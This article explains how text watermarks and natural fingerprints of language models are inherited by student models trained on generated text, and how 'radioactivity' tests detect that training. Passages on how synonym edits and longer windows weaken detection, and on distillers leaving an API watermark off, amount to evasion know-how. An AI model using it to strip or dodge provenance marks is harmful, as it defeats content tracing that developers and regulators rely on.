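# Inherited watermarks and model fingerprints in language models trained on generated text

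## How one model's text becomes another model's training data

Text generated by a large language model carries statistical regularities specific to that model. Sometimes a developer deliberately adds one, called a *watermark*, by using a secret key to bias the choice of words. Other regularities, such as frequent bullet points or certain stock phrases, result from training without anyone adding them and are called *natural fingerprints*. The word *signature* covers both. If a developer trains another model on the text, that model can acquire the signature, even when a person reading the text would notice nothing odd.

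Companies care about inherited signatures because these can reveal who trained on their models' output. Safety researchers are interested in the inheritance because it is an unusually measurable case of a trait passing between models through data that looks harmless.

### How a model produces text

Models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes how a model generates text one token at a time. The model takes the text so far and computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

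Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a token with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

$$\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, normally 1. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the leading token gets 73% of the probability. At 0.5 it gets 88%, and at 2 it gets 62%. Low temperatures make the text more predictable and high ones make it more varied. Many systems also cut off the unlikely tail. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes some threshold.

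A model's generated text is sampled from a distribution $q$ that depends on the model's logits and on everything done to them before sampling, such as applying a temperature, a cutoff or a watermark. A model trained on the text is trained on samples from $q$.

### Distillation on text

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large, slow one assigned to every possible answer. They called this distillation, and their aim was to move the large network's knowledge into one that needed less computation to run. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) adapted the method to machine translation. Kim and Rush used a large model, the *teacher*, to translate a set of source sentences, then trained a smaller *student* on the translations as if human translators had written them. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the translation literature, calls training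 on the teacher's probabilities "soft" distillation and training on its finished output "hard" or "offline" distillation.

*Distillation on text*, the hard kind, requires only a file of the teacher's saved replies, not access to its probabilities. Anyone who can use a chatbot can therefore do it, and AI companies have publicly accused rivals of doing it without permission.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* for under 600 dollars using text from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the project, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B (that is, trained the already trained model a little further) on 52,000 demonstrations generated with text-davinci-003. In a preliminary evaluation, Alpaca answered single instructions much as text-davinci-003 did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek later fine-tuned six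 Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples. Other groups then built their own datasets of mathematics and coding problems with reasoning text from R1, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Much of the evidence on inherited watermarks comes from one experiment, which Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) report in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They used Meta's chat model Llama-2-chat 7B as the teacher. They prompted it with an instruction and three examples of instruction/answer pairs, and asked it for the next twenty pairs. After removing unfinished answers and near-duplicate instructions, they had 100,000 pairs, about 14 million tokens. The student was the older Llama-1 7B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. Before this training, when asked for three things a person can do to protect the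 environment, Llama-1 gave an answer and then continued with what looks like a teacher's grading rubric. After three training passes over the 100,000 pairs, it gave a numbered list and stopped.

That is the content a developer wants to transfer. The student also picks up things nobody asked for.

### Why a student copies more than content

Suppose a sentence could continue with either "big" or "large", and people choose each word half the time, but the teacher picks "large" 60% of the time. A reader couldn't detect this preference from a single sentence, since either word is normal there.

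During training, the student assigns a probability to every token at each position, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually appears. Over many samples from $q$, the average penalty for a student with distribution $p$ approaches

$$L(p) = -\sum_k q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

which is the *cross-entropy* between teacher and student. Here are its values in the two-word example, with natural logarithms:

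| Student's probability of "large" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.696 |

The even-handed student, the one that matches human usage, pays more than the student that shares the teacher's tilt. Overshooting costs too.

This holds for any number of tokens, and the proof is short. It uses the fact that $\log x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Compare a student $p$ with one that matches the teacher exactly:

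$$L(p)-L(q) = -\sum_k q(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)} \;\ge\; -\sum_k q(k)\left(\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}-1\right) = \sum_k q(k)-\sum_k p(k) = 0$$

The last step works because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. (The penalty is even larger if the student gives any probability to tokens the teacher never generates.) The penalty therefore reaches its minimum only when $p = q$. This means the student is trained to match every tilt in $q$, whether or not the tilt carries meaning or a reader could see it.

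Hinton and colleagues derived the same thing from the side of the training updates. At a temperature of 1, the slope of the penalty with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. An update raises the logit of any token that the student underrates and lowers that of any token it overrates, and the pressure disappears only when the two probabilities agree. Their student could see the teacher's probabilities directly, but text works too. Kim and Rush pointed out that sampling sentences from the teacher gives an estimate of the very loss that full access to its probabilities would give. (In practice they trained on a single high-probability translation per sentence, which worked well for translation but gives the student a much narrower target than the teacher's full distribution.)

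### What limits the copying

The argument describes where training pushes the student, and a real student rarely gets all the way there.

The student model trains on a finite number of samples. If the teacher chooses "large" 60% of the time, the share of "large" in 100 draws will typically miss 60% by about five percentage points. In 10,000 draws it will miss by about half a point. Most contexts in a real dataset occur only once, so the student has to pool evidence across similar contexts. A bias toward certain words should be easy to learn this way if it is the same everywhere, and harder if it changes with the preceding words.

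The student's capacity also matters, because a small model typically cannot match its teacher's probabilities exactly, as Hinton and colleagues noted. Other training data dilutes the teacher's tilt. Kim and Rush wrote the ideal target for a student trained on both ordinary text and teacher text as a mixture of the two distributions, weighted by how much each counts in training. If 5% of the examples come from a teacher that picks "large" 60% of the time, and the other 95% use it half the time, the best possible student picks "large" 50.5% of the time.

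Finally, training can end before the gap closes. If the two-word student starts at 50% and each update changes its logits directly, with a step size of 1, it moves to 55%, then 57.5%, then 58.7%. Each step is smaller because the remaining gap is smaller. Fine-tuning runs tend to be short. DeepSeek, for example, made two or three passes over its data while shrinking the step size to a tenth of its starting value. Some of the gap may well remain when such runs end. Consistent with this, Sander and colleagues found that the more closely a student fit its training data, the easier it was to detect the watermark it had inherited.

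### How a tiny bias becomes visible

A half-point preference for one word can't be detected in a single reply. Detecting it requires statistics across many replies, and repeated coin flips are the simplest illustration.

If you suspect that a coin favours heads, the *null hypothesis* is that it is fair. You flip it 100 times and get 60 heads. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true, and here it is about 0.03. A fair coin will occasionally give a result like this, so you might be suspicious but couldn't be sure.

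Now suppose the coin's bias is much smaller, and it lands heads 51% of the time. For long runs, Fernandez gives the standard formula

$$Z = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{expected rate}}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of flips and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of a single flip under the null hypothesis, which is 0.5 for a fair coin. A larger $Z$ means a smaller p-value. The important part is the square root. The bias stays at one percentage point however long you flip, but the noise around it shrinks as $N$ grows.

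| Flips, with 51% heads | Z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.35 | about 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | about 0.02 |
| 225,000 | 9.5 | about $10^{-21}$ |
| 600,000 | 15.5 | about $10^{-54}$ |

Three hundred flips correspond to a reply of a few paragraphs, which is too short to distinguish the bias from chance. The two larger counts come from Sander and colleagues' test for inherited watermarks, which used 225,000 tokens when they could read the student's probabilities and 600,000 when they could read only its replies. Their null hypothesis was that the student had never trained on the teacher's watermarked text.

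Even a small effect can produce a p-value of $10^{-21}$, as it does in the table for a coin that is very nearly fair. The formula also assumes that the flips are independent, but tokens often aren't, because models repeat phrases. A test that counts the same phrase a thousand times will greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

### Where the word "radioactive" comes from

Researchers were tracing data through training before the idea was applied to chatbots. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) worked with image classifiers, which name what is in a picture. They wanted to alter a set of images imperceptibly and later prove that a given classifier had trained on them. They called the altered images "isotopes" of the originals, and took the name "radioactive data" from the radioactive markers that doctors follow through the body.

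An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, its features, and compares them with a stored list of weights for each class, such as "goldfish" or "suspension bridge". Sablayrolles and colleagues picked a secret random direction in feature space for each class, then adjusted the pixels of that class's images until their features moved slightly in that direction. Training builds a class's weights from the features of its images, so the weights shift in that direction too. A network trained from scratch arranges its features differently from the network used to mark the images, so the researchers first used unmarked images to fit a mapping between the two. They then measured how well the suspect network's weights aligned with the secret directions. If the network has never seen the marked images, any alignment is due to chance, and the distribution of chance alignments is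 known exactly. The researchers used this distribution to calculate a p-value for each class, then combined these into a single p-value.

The test worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million pictures. With marks on only 1% of the training images, the researchers reported a p-value of $10^{-4}$ for a network trained from scratch, and its accuracy barely changed. Two existing networks trained without the marks got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as expected. When the researchers could see a network's outputs but not its weights, they used a simpler test that needed marks on about 20% of the images. They also tried distillation, training a second network on the output probabilities of one trained on marked images. The test detected the mark in the second network with a p-value below $10^{-3}$ as long as at least 2% of the original images were marked.

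The paper assumes that whoever trains the network isn't looking for marks, and says that analyzing the feature space would probably expose the marks.

They also explained why an ordinary image watermark would not have worked. A classifier is trained to predict the label, so it doesn't learn features of the image that don't help with that. Their mark survived because they had tied it to the class. A language model is trained to predict the text itself, so by the cross-entropy argument, a tilt in the text is already part of the target and doesn't need to be tied to a label. Sander and colleagues adopted the word *radioactivity* for language models, where it is the property of training text that leaves a statistically detectable trace in a model trained on it.

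### Signatures by design and by accident

The cross-entropy argument applies both to a tilt that somebody put into the text deliberately and to one that arose by accident, but the difference matters a great deal for detecting inheritance.

The watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) adds a constant to the logits of certain tokens, the *green list*, just before sampling. In the example above, adding about 0.4 to the logit of "large" turns an even split into 60/40. In the scheme that Sander and colleagues used, a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine the list, so the bias changes from place to place and looks like noise to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recompute the list at every position and knows in advance how often unmarked text would contain green-list tokens by chance.

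McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, describe natural fingerprints as slight, unintended differences in how often a model uses particular words and grammatical forms. Changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, can be enough to produce them. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models of the same size on exactly the same data and changed only the seed. A simple classifier that counted tokens identified the right model 44.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

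A fingerprint has no key, and the rate at which it would appear by chance isn't known in advance. The tester has to estimate from other models' text how common a pattern would be without inheritance. That estimate can be wrong, since two models may share a pattern because both trained on the same web pages. McGovern and colleagues found that fingerprints often persist across models of the same family, and suspect that the training data produces them.

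## How a watermark is put into generated text and read back

Sander and colleagues tested inheritance with two watermarking schemes. One raises the probability of certain tokens. The other leaves the probabilities unchanged but replaces the random choice of each token with a choice that only looks random.

### Adding the green list

The scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* goes through four steps for every token:

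1. A hash function, which scrambles its input into a random-looking number, combines the secret key with the $k$ preceding tokens. These tokens are the *watermark window*.
2. That number is the starting point, or seed, for a random number generator, which marks a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary green. The rest is red.
3. The program adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. The program applies softmax and samples a token as usual.

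The hash can be very simple. Every token in the vocabulary has a number. For a window of two tokens, numbered $a$ and $b$, and a key $s$, Sander and colleagues calculate the seed as the remainder when $as + b$ is divided by $2^{64}-1$. The same key and window always produce the same green list, and changing either produces an unrelated one.

Adding $\delta$ to a logit multiplies that token's weight in the softmax by $e^\delta$. Sander and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 3$, which multiplies the weight of green tokens by about 20. Suppose the model has no preference at all, so that every token is equally likely. The green tokens start with 25% of the probability and end with

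$$\frac{\gamma e^{\delta}}{\gamma e^{\delta} + (1-\gamma)} = \frac{0.25 \times 20.1}{0.25 \times 20.1 + 0.75} \approx 87\%$$

This is the best case for the watermark, and real text doesn't reach it, but the effect on a single choice can be even larger. If "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "large" is green, the probability of "large" rises from 50% to 95%.

### Counting green tokens

The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position and checks whether the token that actually appears is on it. The null hypothesis is that the writer, human or machine, knew nothing about the lists. Each token then has a probability $\gamma$ of being green, and the number of green tokens among $N$ follows a binomial distribution, like heads in $N$ flips of a weighted coin. If $G$ is the number of green tokens, the earlier formula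 for $Z$ becomes

$$Z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The opening example in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* is a 36-token passage generated with $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$. The expected number of green tokens by chance is 9. The detector counted 28, so $Z$ is 19 divided by 2.6, or about 7.3. The paper reports 7.4, with a p-value of $6\times10^{-14}$.

That p-value comes from approximating the binomial distribution with a bell curve, which works poorly for a short text this far from the average. The exact binomial probability of 28 or more green tokens is about $5\times10^{-11}$, several hundred times larger. Both values are too small to attribute to luck, but the gap between them is a good reason to be careful with extreme p-values. Sander and colleagues use the exact binomial calculation.

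To keep repeated phrases from inflating the count, the detector should score each combination of window and token only once.

The researchers tested the scheme on about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens, which the small open model OPT-1.3B wrote as continuations of news-like web text. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $\delta$ to 2, and counted a passage as watermarked if $Z$ was above 4. The test flagged 98.4% of the watermarked passages and none of the unmarked ones. In theory, an unmarked text would score above 4 about 3 times in 100,000, and 500 passages are far too few to confirm a rate that low.

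### Why predictable text carries little watermark

*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. When entropy is low, one token has almost all the probability, so the watermark can do little to change which token is chosen.

After "Barack", for instance, a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99%. The simplest version of the green-list scheme bans red tokens, so the model couldn't write the name whenever "Obama" was red. Adding $\delta$ instead only makes a red "Obama" less likely. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, $\delta$ is 3, and green tokens hold a quarter of the remaining 1%, its probability is still 94%. Averaged over random green lists, the chance of a green token at this position is about 29%, compared with 25% in unmarked text.

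By the formula for $Z$, a text made up entirely of such positions would need about 2,300 tokens to reach a $Z$ of 4, while one made up of completely open choices would need about eight.

Real prose is somewhere in between. With the settings in the OPT-1.3B test, completely open choices would have produced about 176 green tokens in a 200-token passage, but the actual average was 159.5. The test mostly missed low-entropy passages, and it caught every remaining passage when the researchers set aside the quarter with the lowest entropy. In one of the failures, the model had memorised a sports report and reproduced it almost word for word, so there was no real choice of tokens, and $Z$ was −1.13.

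The same limit applies to a student model, because text where the teacher had only one sensible option contains no bias for the student to learn. Sets of mathematics and coding problems, like the ones developers built from DeepSeek-R1's output, may therefore pass on less of a watermark than ordinary prose does, though I expect the reasoning text around the answers to carry more of it than the answers themselves.

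### How long the window should be

The window length, $k$, involves a trade-off between secrecy and robustness. With a window of one token, the same green list applies after every "the", so the teacher avoids the same nouns after "the" in everything it writes. Anyone with enough of its text could count which words follow "the" unusually often and reconstruct part of the list without the key. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 lists to work out at $k=1$, 2.5 billion at $k=2$, and about $6\times10^{18}$ at $k=4$.

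Editing removes a watermark more easily when the window is longer. Replacing a token changes the green list at each of the next $k$ positions, so one edit can erase the evidence at $k+1$ positions. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, 81% of positions keep both their token and their window when $k=1$, but only 59% do when $k=4$. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* recommends a window of two or three tokens for this basic scheme, and Sander and colleagues used two in their main experiment.

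Longer windows also make a watermark harder to inherit, because any particular window appears less often in the student's training text and the student has fewer chances to learn the preference attached to it. Sander and colleagues found weaker traces in students as the window length $k$ grew.

### Replacing the random draw

Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner devised a scheme that, unlike the green list, doesn't change the model's probabilities. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Aaronson's November 2022 description of the idea, in which the program picks the next token pseudorandomly, using a function whose key only the model's owner knows.

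In the version that Sander and colleagues set out, the key and the window again produce a seed. The random number generator uses it to give every token $v$ in the vocabulary a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token a probability $p_v$, the program chooses the token with the largest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 40%, and the generator gives them $R$ values of 0.5 and 0.7. "Large" scores $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.32$ and "big" scores $0.7^{1/0.4} \approx 0.41$, so the program writes "big". The exponent is larger for less likely tokens, which lowers their scores, so an unlikely token needs an $R$ very close to 1 to be chosen.

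The handicap is exactly the right size. Over random keys, $R_v$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that $R_v^{1/p_v}$ is below some value $x$ is $x^{p_v}$. For token $v$ to win with a score of $x$, all the other tokens must score below $x$, which happens with probability $x^{1-p_v}$ because their probabilities add up to $1-p_v$. The total probability that $v$ wins is therefore

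$$\int_0^1 p_v\,x^{p_v-1}\,x^{1-p_v}\,dx = \int_0^1 p_v\,dx = p_v$$

"Large" is still chosen 60% of the time, averaged over all possible keys. Researchers call such a watermark *distortion-free* or *non-distortionary*.

To read the watermark back, the detector looks up the $R$ of each token in the text and adds up $-\ln(1-R)$. A token with an $R$ of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with an $R$ of 0.99 contributes 4.6. In unmarked text the contributions average 1, so $N$ tokens should total about $N$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. The exact distribution of this total is a gamma distribution, which gives the p-value. Watermarked text scores higher because the program favoured tokens with a large $R$.

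If every token is an even choice between two words, the average contribution per token is 1.5. A hundred such tokens total about 150, compared with the 100, give or take 10, expected by chance. Like the green list, this scheme requires entropy, because if the model is certain of every token, the average goes back to 1 and the watermark disappears.

### What a student can learn from distortion-free text

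A student can pick up a watermark that leaves the teacher's distribution unchanged, unless the owner uses a fresh key for every token. A detector has to use the same key as the generator, so in practice an owner would mark many replies with one key or a few.

Suppose that after the window "in a", one key gives "big" an $R$ of 0.9 and "large" an $R$ of 0.4. If these are the only two candidates, "big" wins whenever the model gives it a probability above about 10%. A teacher that gives the two words equal probability will therefore write "big" after this window every time, though under another key it might always write "large". The average over keys is 50/50, but the student trains on text from only one key, for which the distribution $q$ puts all its weight on "big".

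The cross-entropy argument applies to that $q$, so training pushes the student toward "big" after "in a". The bias at this window is more extreme than the green list's 95%. Other windows favour "large", however, so the student has to learn preferences window by window. It would not pick up the watermark if it learned only the overall frequency of the two words. Sander and colleagues detected both kinds of watermark in students, so a watermark that is distortion-free in this sense can still be inherited.

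Under the plain scheme, the fixed key, the window and the probabilities completely determine the choice of each token, so a model gives the same answer each time someone asks it the same question. Users might notice this repetition.

### SynthID-Text

Google's Gemini chatbot uses a distortion-free watermark called SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

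The program draws candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off in rounds. The key and a window of four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with separate scores for each round. In each pair, the token with the higher score advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

A tournament with a single round shows why the pairs matter. Suppose the model again gives "large" 60% and "big" 40%, and "large" has the higher score. "Large" then wins unless both candidates are "big", which happens 16% of the time. The table compares this with a match between three candidates.

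| Word with the higher score | "Large" wins, two candidates | "Large" wins, three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| "large" | 84% | 93.6% |
| "big" | 36% | 21.6% |
| Average | 60% | 57.6% |

With two candidates, the average is exactly the model's 60%. Using three makes the watermark stronger but shifts the average, so the scheme is no longer distortion-free. SynthID-Text supports both options, and Google chose two candidates for Gemini.

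Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence but uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less. To detect the watermark, they average a text's token scores over all rounds. Unmarked text should average 0.5, and watermarked text averages higher. In their tests on open models, this method detected watermarked text better than Aaronson and Kirchner's did for texts of the same length, especially at low temperatures.

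"Non-distortionary" has several meanings. The weakest covers each token separately but not a whole reply, because a window that occurs twice gets the same bias twice, which can make a model repeat itself in loops. SynthID-Text therefore skips the watermark when a window has already appeared in the reply. This preserves the distribution of a single reply, averaged over keys, although different replies to the same prompt become more alike.

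This memory normally lasts for one reply, which matters for a student trained on many replies. The same window gets the same bias again in the next reply, so a file of 100,000 replies can repeat a preference many times, even though no single reply does. The program could remember windows across many replies, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that stronger guarantees of this kind can make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation. Sander and colleagues did not include SynthID-Text in their experiments, so whether a student inherits its watermark has to be tested separately.

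There is strong evidence that a watermark can preserve the quality of text for users. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses, with and without the watermark. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both within chance. However, these ratings don't measure what a student model would learn from the text.

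### Watermarks in commercial use

Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarking with its SynthID tool in May 2024 and cautioned that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". By October it had released the text tool for other developers to use (AIwire, 2024). For two years, few other big chatbot makers watermarked their text. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024, after a survey in which almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it were watermarked.

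Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make generated content identifiable by machine. Systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice. According to *Anthropic to embed hidden watermarks in Claude AI content* (Canakci, 2026), the company's text watermark covers Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August, wherever people use them.

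OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain. It will reach ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Search Engine Journal gives detection rates from OpenAI's own tests, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake:

| English passages | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | about 80% |
| 400 tokens | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, separate editing test, no edits | about 92% |
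| Same test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Same test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that detection was much worse for mathematics and recipes, as expected from the entropy argument. For now, OpenAI is giving only approved researchers and expert organisations access to the detector. Google opened its SynthID Detector worldwide on 7 October, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos.

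Developers who want training text in bulk usually get it through an API, which lets a program query a model automatically. Of the two newer watermarks, Anthropic's covers the API for supported models, while OpenAI's is off by default there, so a developer collecting ChatGPT-style answers to train a student model can leave it off.

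## What it means for a model to inherit a watermark, and how this is tested

Testing whether a student model has inherited a watermark means examining the model, whereas an ordinary watermark detector examines a text. The student can produce any amount of text for the test, but perhaps only a small part of its training data was watermarked. Sander and colleagues defined inheritance in terms of a statistical test on the student, then built tests sensitive enough to detect it.

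### Two definitions of radioactivity

Both definitions involve a statistical test $T$, its null hypothesis $H_0$ and a threshold $\alpha$.

- **Text radioactivity.** A dataset $D$ is $\alpha$-radioactive for $T$ if $H_0$ holds for any student that did not train on $D$, and $T$ can reject $H_0$ with a p-value below $\alpha$.
- **Model radioactivity.** A teacher is $\alpha$-radioactive for $T$ if $H_0$ holds for any student that did not train on the teacher's outputs, and $T$ can reject $H_0$ with a p-value below $\alpha$.

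The condition on $H_0$ protects innocent developers, because if $H_0$ could be false for a student that never saw the text, rejecting it would not show that the student had trained on that text. The condition on the p-value requires the test to find enough evidence against $H_0$.

Radioactivity in this sense depends partly on the test. Scoring more tokens can lower the p-value from 0.1 to $10^{-10}$ without any change in the student, so $\alpha$ measures how sure the tester can be, not how much the student's writing has changed. A high p-value doesn't rule out an inherited watermark, because the test may have been too weak to detect it.

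The definition of model radioactivity is useful when the tester doesn't know which of the teacher's outputs the student used, for example whether they were in English, French or German. The tester can run a separate test for each language and combine the results with Fisher's method, which adds up $-2\ln p$ over the tests and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. Five independent tests that each give a p-value of 0.05 have a combined p-value of about 0.0009.

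Even a very small p-value does not show how the watermark reached the student. Sander and colleagues note that crowd workers sometimes use ChatGPT for their tasks, so a developer can train on a chatbot's output without knowing it. In principle, a student could also pick up the watermark from another student's output. $H_0$ would then be false even though the student was never trained on the teacher's own text.

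### What the tester can see

The tester may have *open access* to the student, meaning they can feed it any text and read its token probabilities, or *closed access*, meaning they see only its replies. Closed access is usual with commercial chatbots.

The test also depends on what the tester knows about the training data. In a *known-data test*, the teacher's owner has kept every reply the teacher generated for a suspicious customer, and the student's training text includes some of those replies. In an *unknown-data test*, the student's developer has used unidentifiable accounts, so the owner can only generate new text that resembles what the student might have used. Sander and colleagues call these tests "supervised" and "unsupervised", and consider the unsupervised test the most realistic case.

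| | Known data | Unknown data |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Feed the saved replies through the student and score its predictions | Feed new watermarked text through the student and score its predictions |
| Closed access | Ask the student the saved questions and score its answers | Ask new questions and score the answers |

The owner may know more or less precisely which text the developer trained on. If the owner saved 100,000 replies and the developer trained on 5,000 of them, only 5% of the saved text is relevant.

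### Why the ordinary detector finds so little

Running the ordinary watermark detector on a large amount of the student's text works poorly because the green lists of different watermark windows are unrelated. Learning to prefer "large" after "in a" doesn't help a student predict which words are green after "on a". Without the key, it can't work out the lists for windows that were absent from its watermarked training text.

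A 50,000-token vocabulary allows 2.5 billion two-token windows. The 14 million tokens in Sander and colleagues' training set can contain at most 0.6% of them, and if only 5% of the text is watermarked, the watermarked part can contain at most 0.03%. Ordinary writing reuses common windows such as "in the", so the share of windows in a student's output that also appear in the training text is much higher. Still, many of the tokens the detector counts follow windows for which the student learned no bias.

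Those tokens add noise without adding signal. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the scored tokens come after windows the student has learned, and that green tokens are more common there by an excess $e$. The average excess over all the tokens is then $fe$, and the earlier formula for $Z$ becomes

$$Z = \frac{f e \sqrt{N}}{\sigma_0}$$

If $f$ falls by half, the tester needs four times as many tokens to get the same $Z$, but Fernandez found that p-values from the ordinary detector become unreliable at around a million tokens.

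### Feeding watermarked text through the student

With open access, the tester can choose the windows instead of waiting for the student to produce them. Sander and colleagues call this "reading mode". *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the same protocol, which works as follows:

1. The tester takes a text that the teacher generated with the watermark and gives the student the beginning.
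2. The student calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the tester records the most likely one.
3. The tester uses the key and the last $k$ tokens of the teacher's text to rebuild the green list, then checks whether the student's prediction is on it.
4. The tester appends the token that the teacher actually wrote, whatever the student predicted, and repeats the process.

The tester scores the student's predictions, not the text itself, because counting the teacher's green tokens in the text would only detect the teacher's watermark again. The score is meant to show whether the student favours the same tokens that the teacher favoured at a given window.

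In a known-data test, this reproduces the exact contexts from the student's training. In an unknown-data test, the text is new, but it shares many common windows with the training text if the subject and style are similar.

Reading mode needs far fewer tokens than scoring the student's own writing. In an unknown-data test where 10% of the student's training text had the watermark, Sander and colleagues got an average p-value of around $10^{-12}$ from 250,000 predictions in reading mode, compared with $10^{-3}$ from the same number of generated tokens. (Here and in the rest of their results, the average is taken over the exponents, so it isn't strictly a p-value itself.)

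Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, found a similar gap with much less training data. They rephrased 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks with a green-list watermark and fine-tuned four models on them. The median p-value was below 0.05 for ten of the twelve model-benchmark combinations in reading mode, but for only one when they scored just generated text. They were comparing these tests with their own method, so they had less reason to tune them, but this wouldn't easily explain such a large difference between two versions of the same rival method.

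### Getting more out of closed access

A tester with closed access can only examine text the student generates, but can still influence which windows appear in that text. Asking the student questions from its training data helps, because the student is likely to reproduce parts of the answers it learned.

The tester can also ignore irrelevant windows. Sander and colleagues built a filter from the windows in the teacher's watermarked text, using the saved replies in a known-data test and 100,000 newly generated instruction/answer pairs in an unknown-data test. They scored a token from the student only if the window before it was in the filter. If a filter discards 60% of the tokens and none of those carried any signal, it raises $f$ by a factor of 2.5 and cuts $N$ to 40% of its original value, so $Z$ increases by 58%.

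How much the filter helps depends on the setting. In a known-data test with only 1% of the training text watermarked, 75,000 scored tokens gave a p-value of $10^{-12}$ with the filter and $10^{-8}$ without it. In another experiment, with 10% of the training text watermarked and ordinary prompts, the filter improved the average p-value only from $10^{-4.7}$ to $10^{-5.5}$, but it helped more in the worst of the ten runs, where the p-value fell from about 0.013 to 0.0002.

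*Leave No TRACE* (2025) filters by entropy instead, using a separate model to estimate how uncertain each token was and scoring only the most uncertain ones. When Huang and colleagues compared the methods, it detected training in 36 of 60 runs at a threshold of 0.05, while scoring generated text for a green-list watermark detected it in 10. The two methods use different watermarks, however, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version to detect watermarks in text, counting every token but weighting each from 0.1 to 1 depending on entropy.

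The remaining option is to score a lot of text. For their main closed-access tests, Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens and scored 600,000 of them. That takes around 10,000 queries if each answer has 100 tokens. The queries took five hours on a single graphics processor, which is manageable if the tester can run the model, but an API provider could notice or limit so many requests.

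### Why the tester must not count copied phrases

At this scale, small violations of the test's assumptions can produce overwhelming evidence that a model inherited a watermark when it did not. Sander and colleagues use two rules to prevent this.

The first carries over from ordinary watermark detection: the tester scores each combination of window and token only once.

The second rule deals with copying. In reading mode, the student reads text full of green tokens, and language models tend to repeat phrases from earlier in the text. Sander and colleagues give the example "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." Suppose "nice" is green after the window "weather is". When the student reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because it has just read that sentence. The prediction is green, but the student would make it even if it had never trained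 on the teacher's text.

The tester therefore scores the prediction after the first "weather is" and skips the second. In general, the tester in reading mode skips any window that has already appeared in the text the student can see. With closed access, the tester skips any window that appeared in the prompt. Otherwise, if a watermarked prompt asked the student to repeat a sentence, any model that complied would look radioactive.

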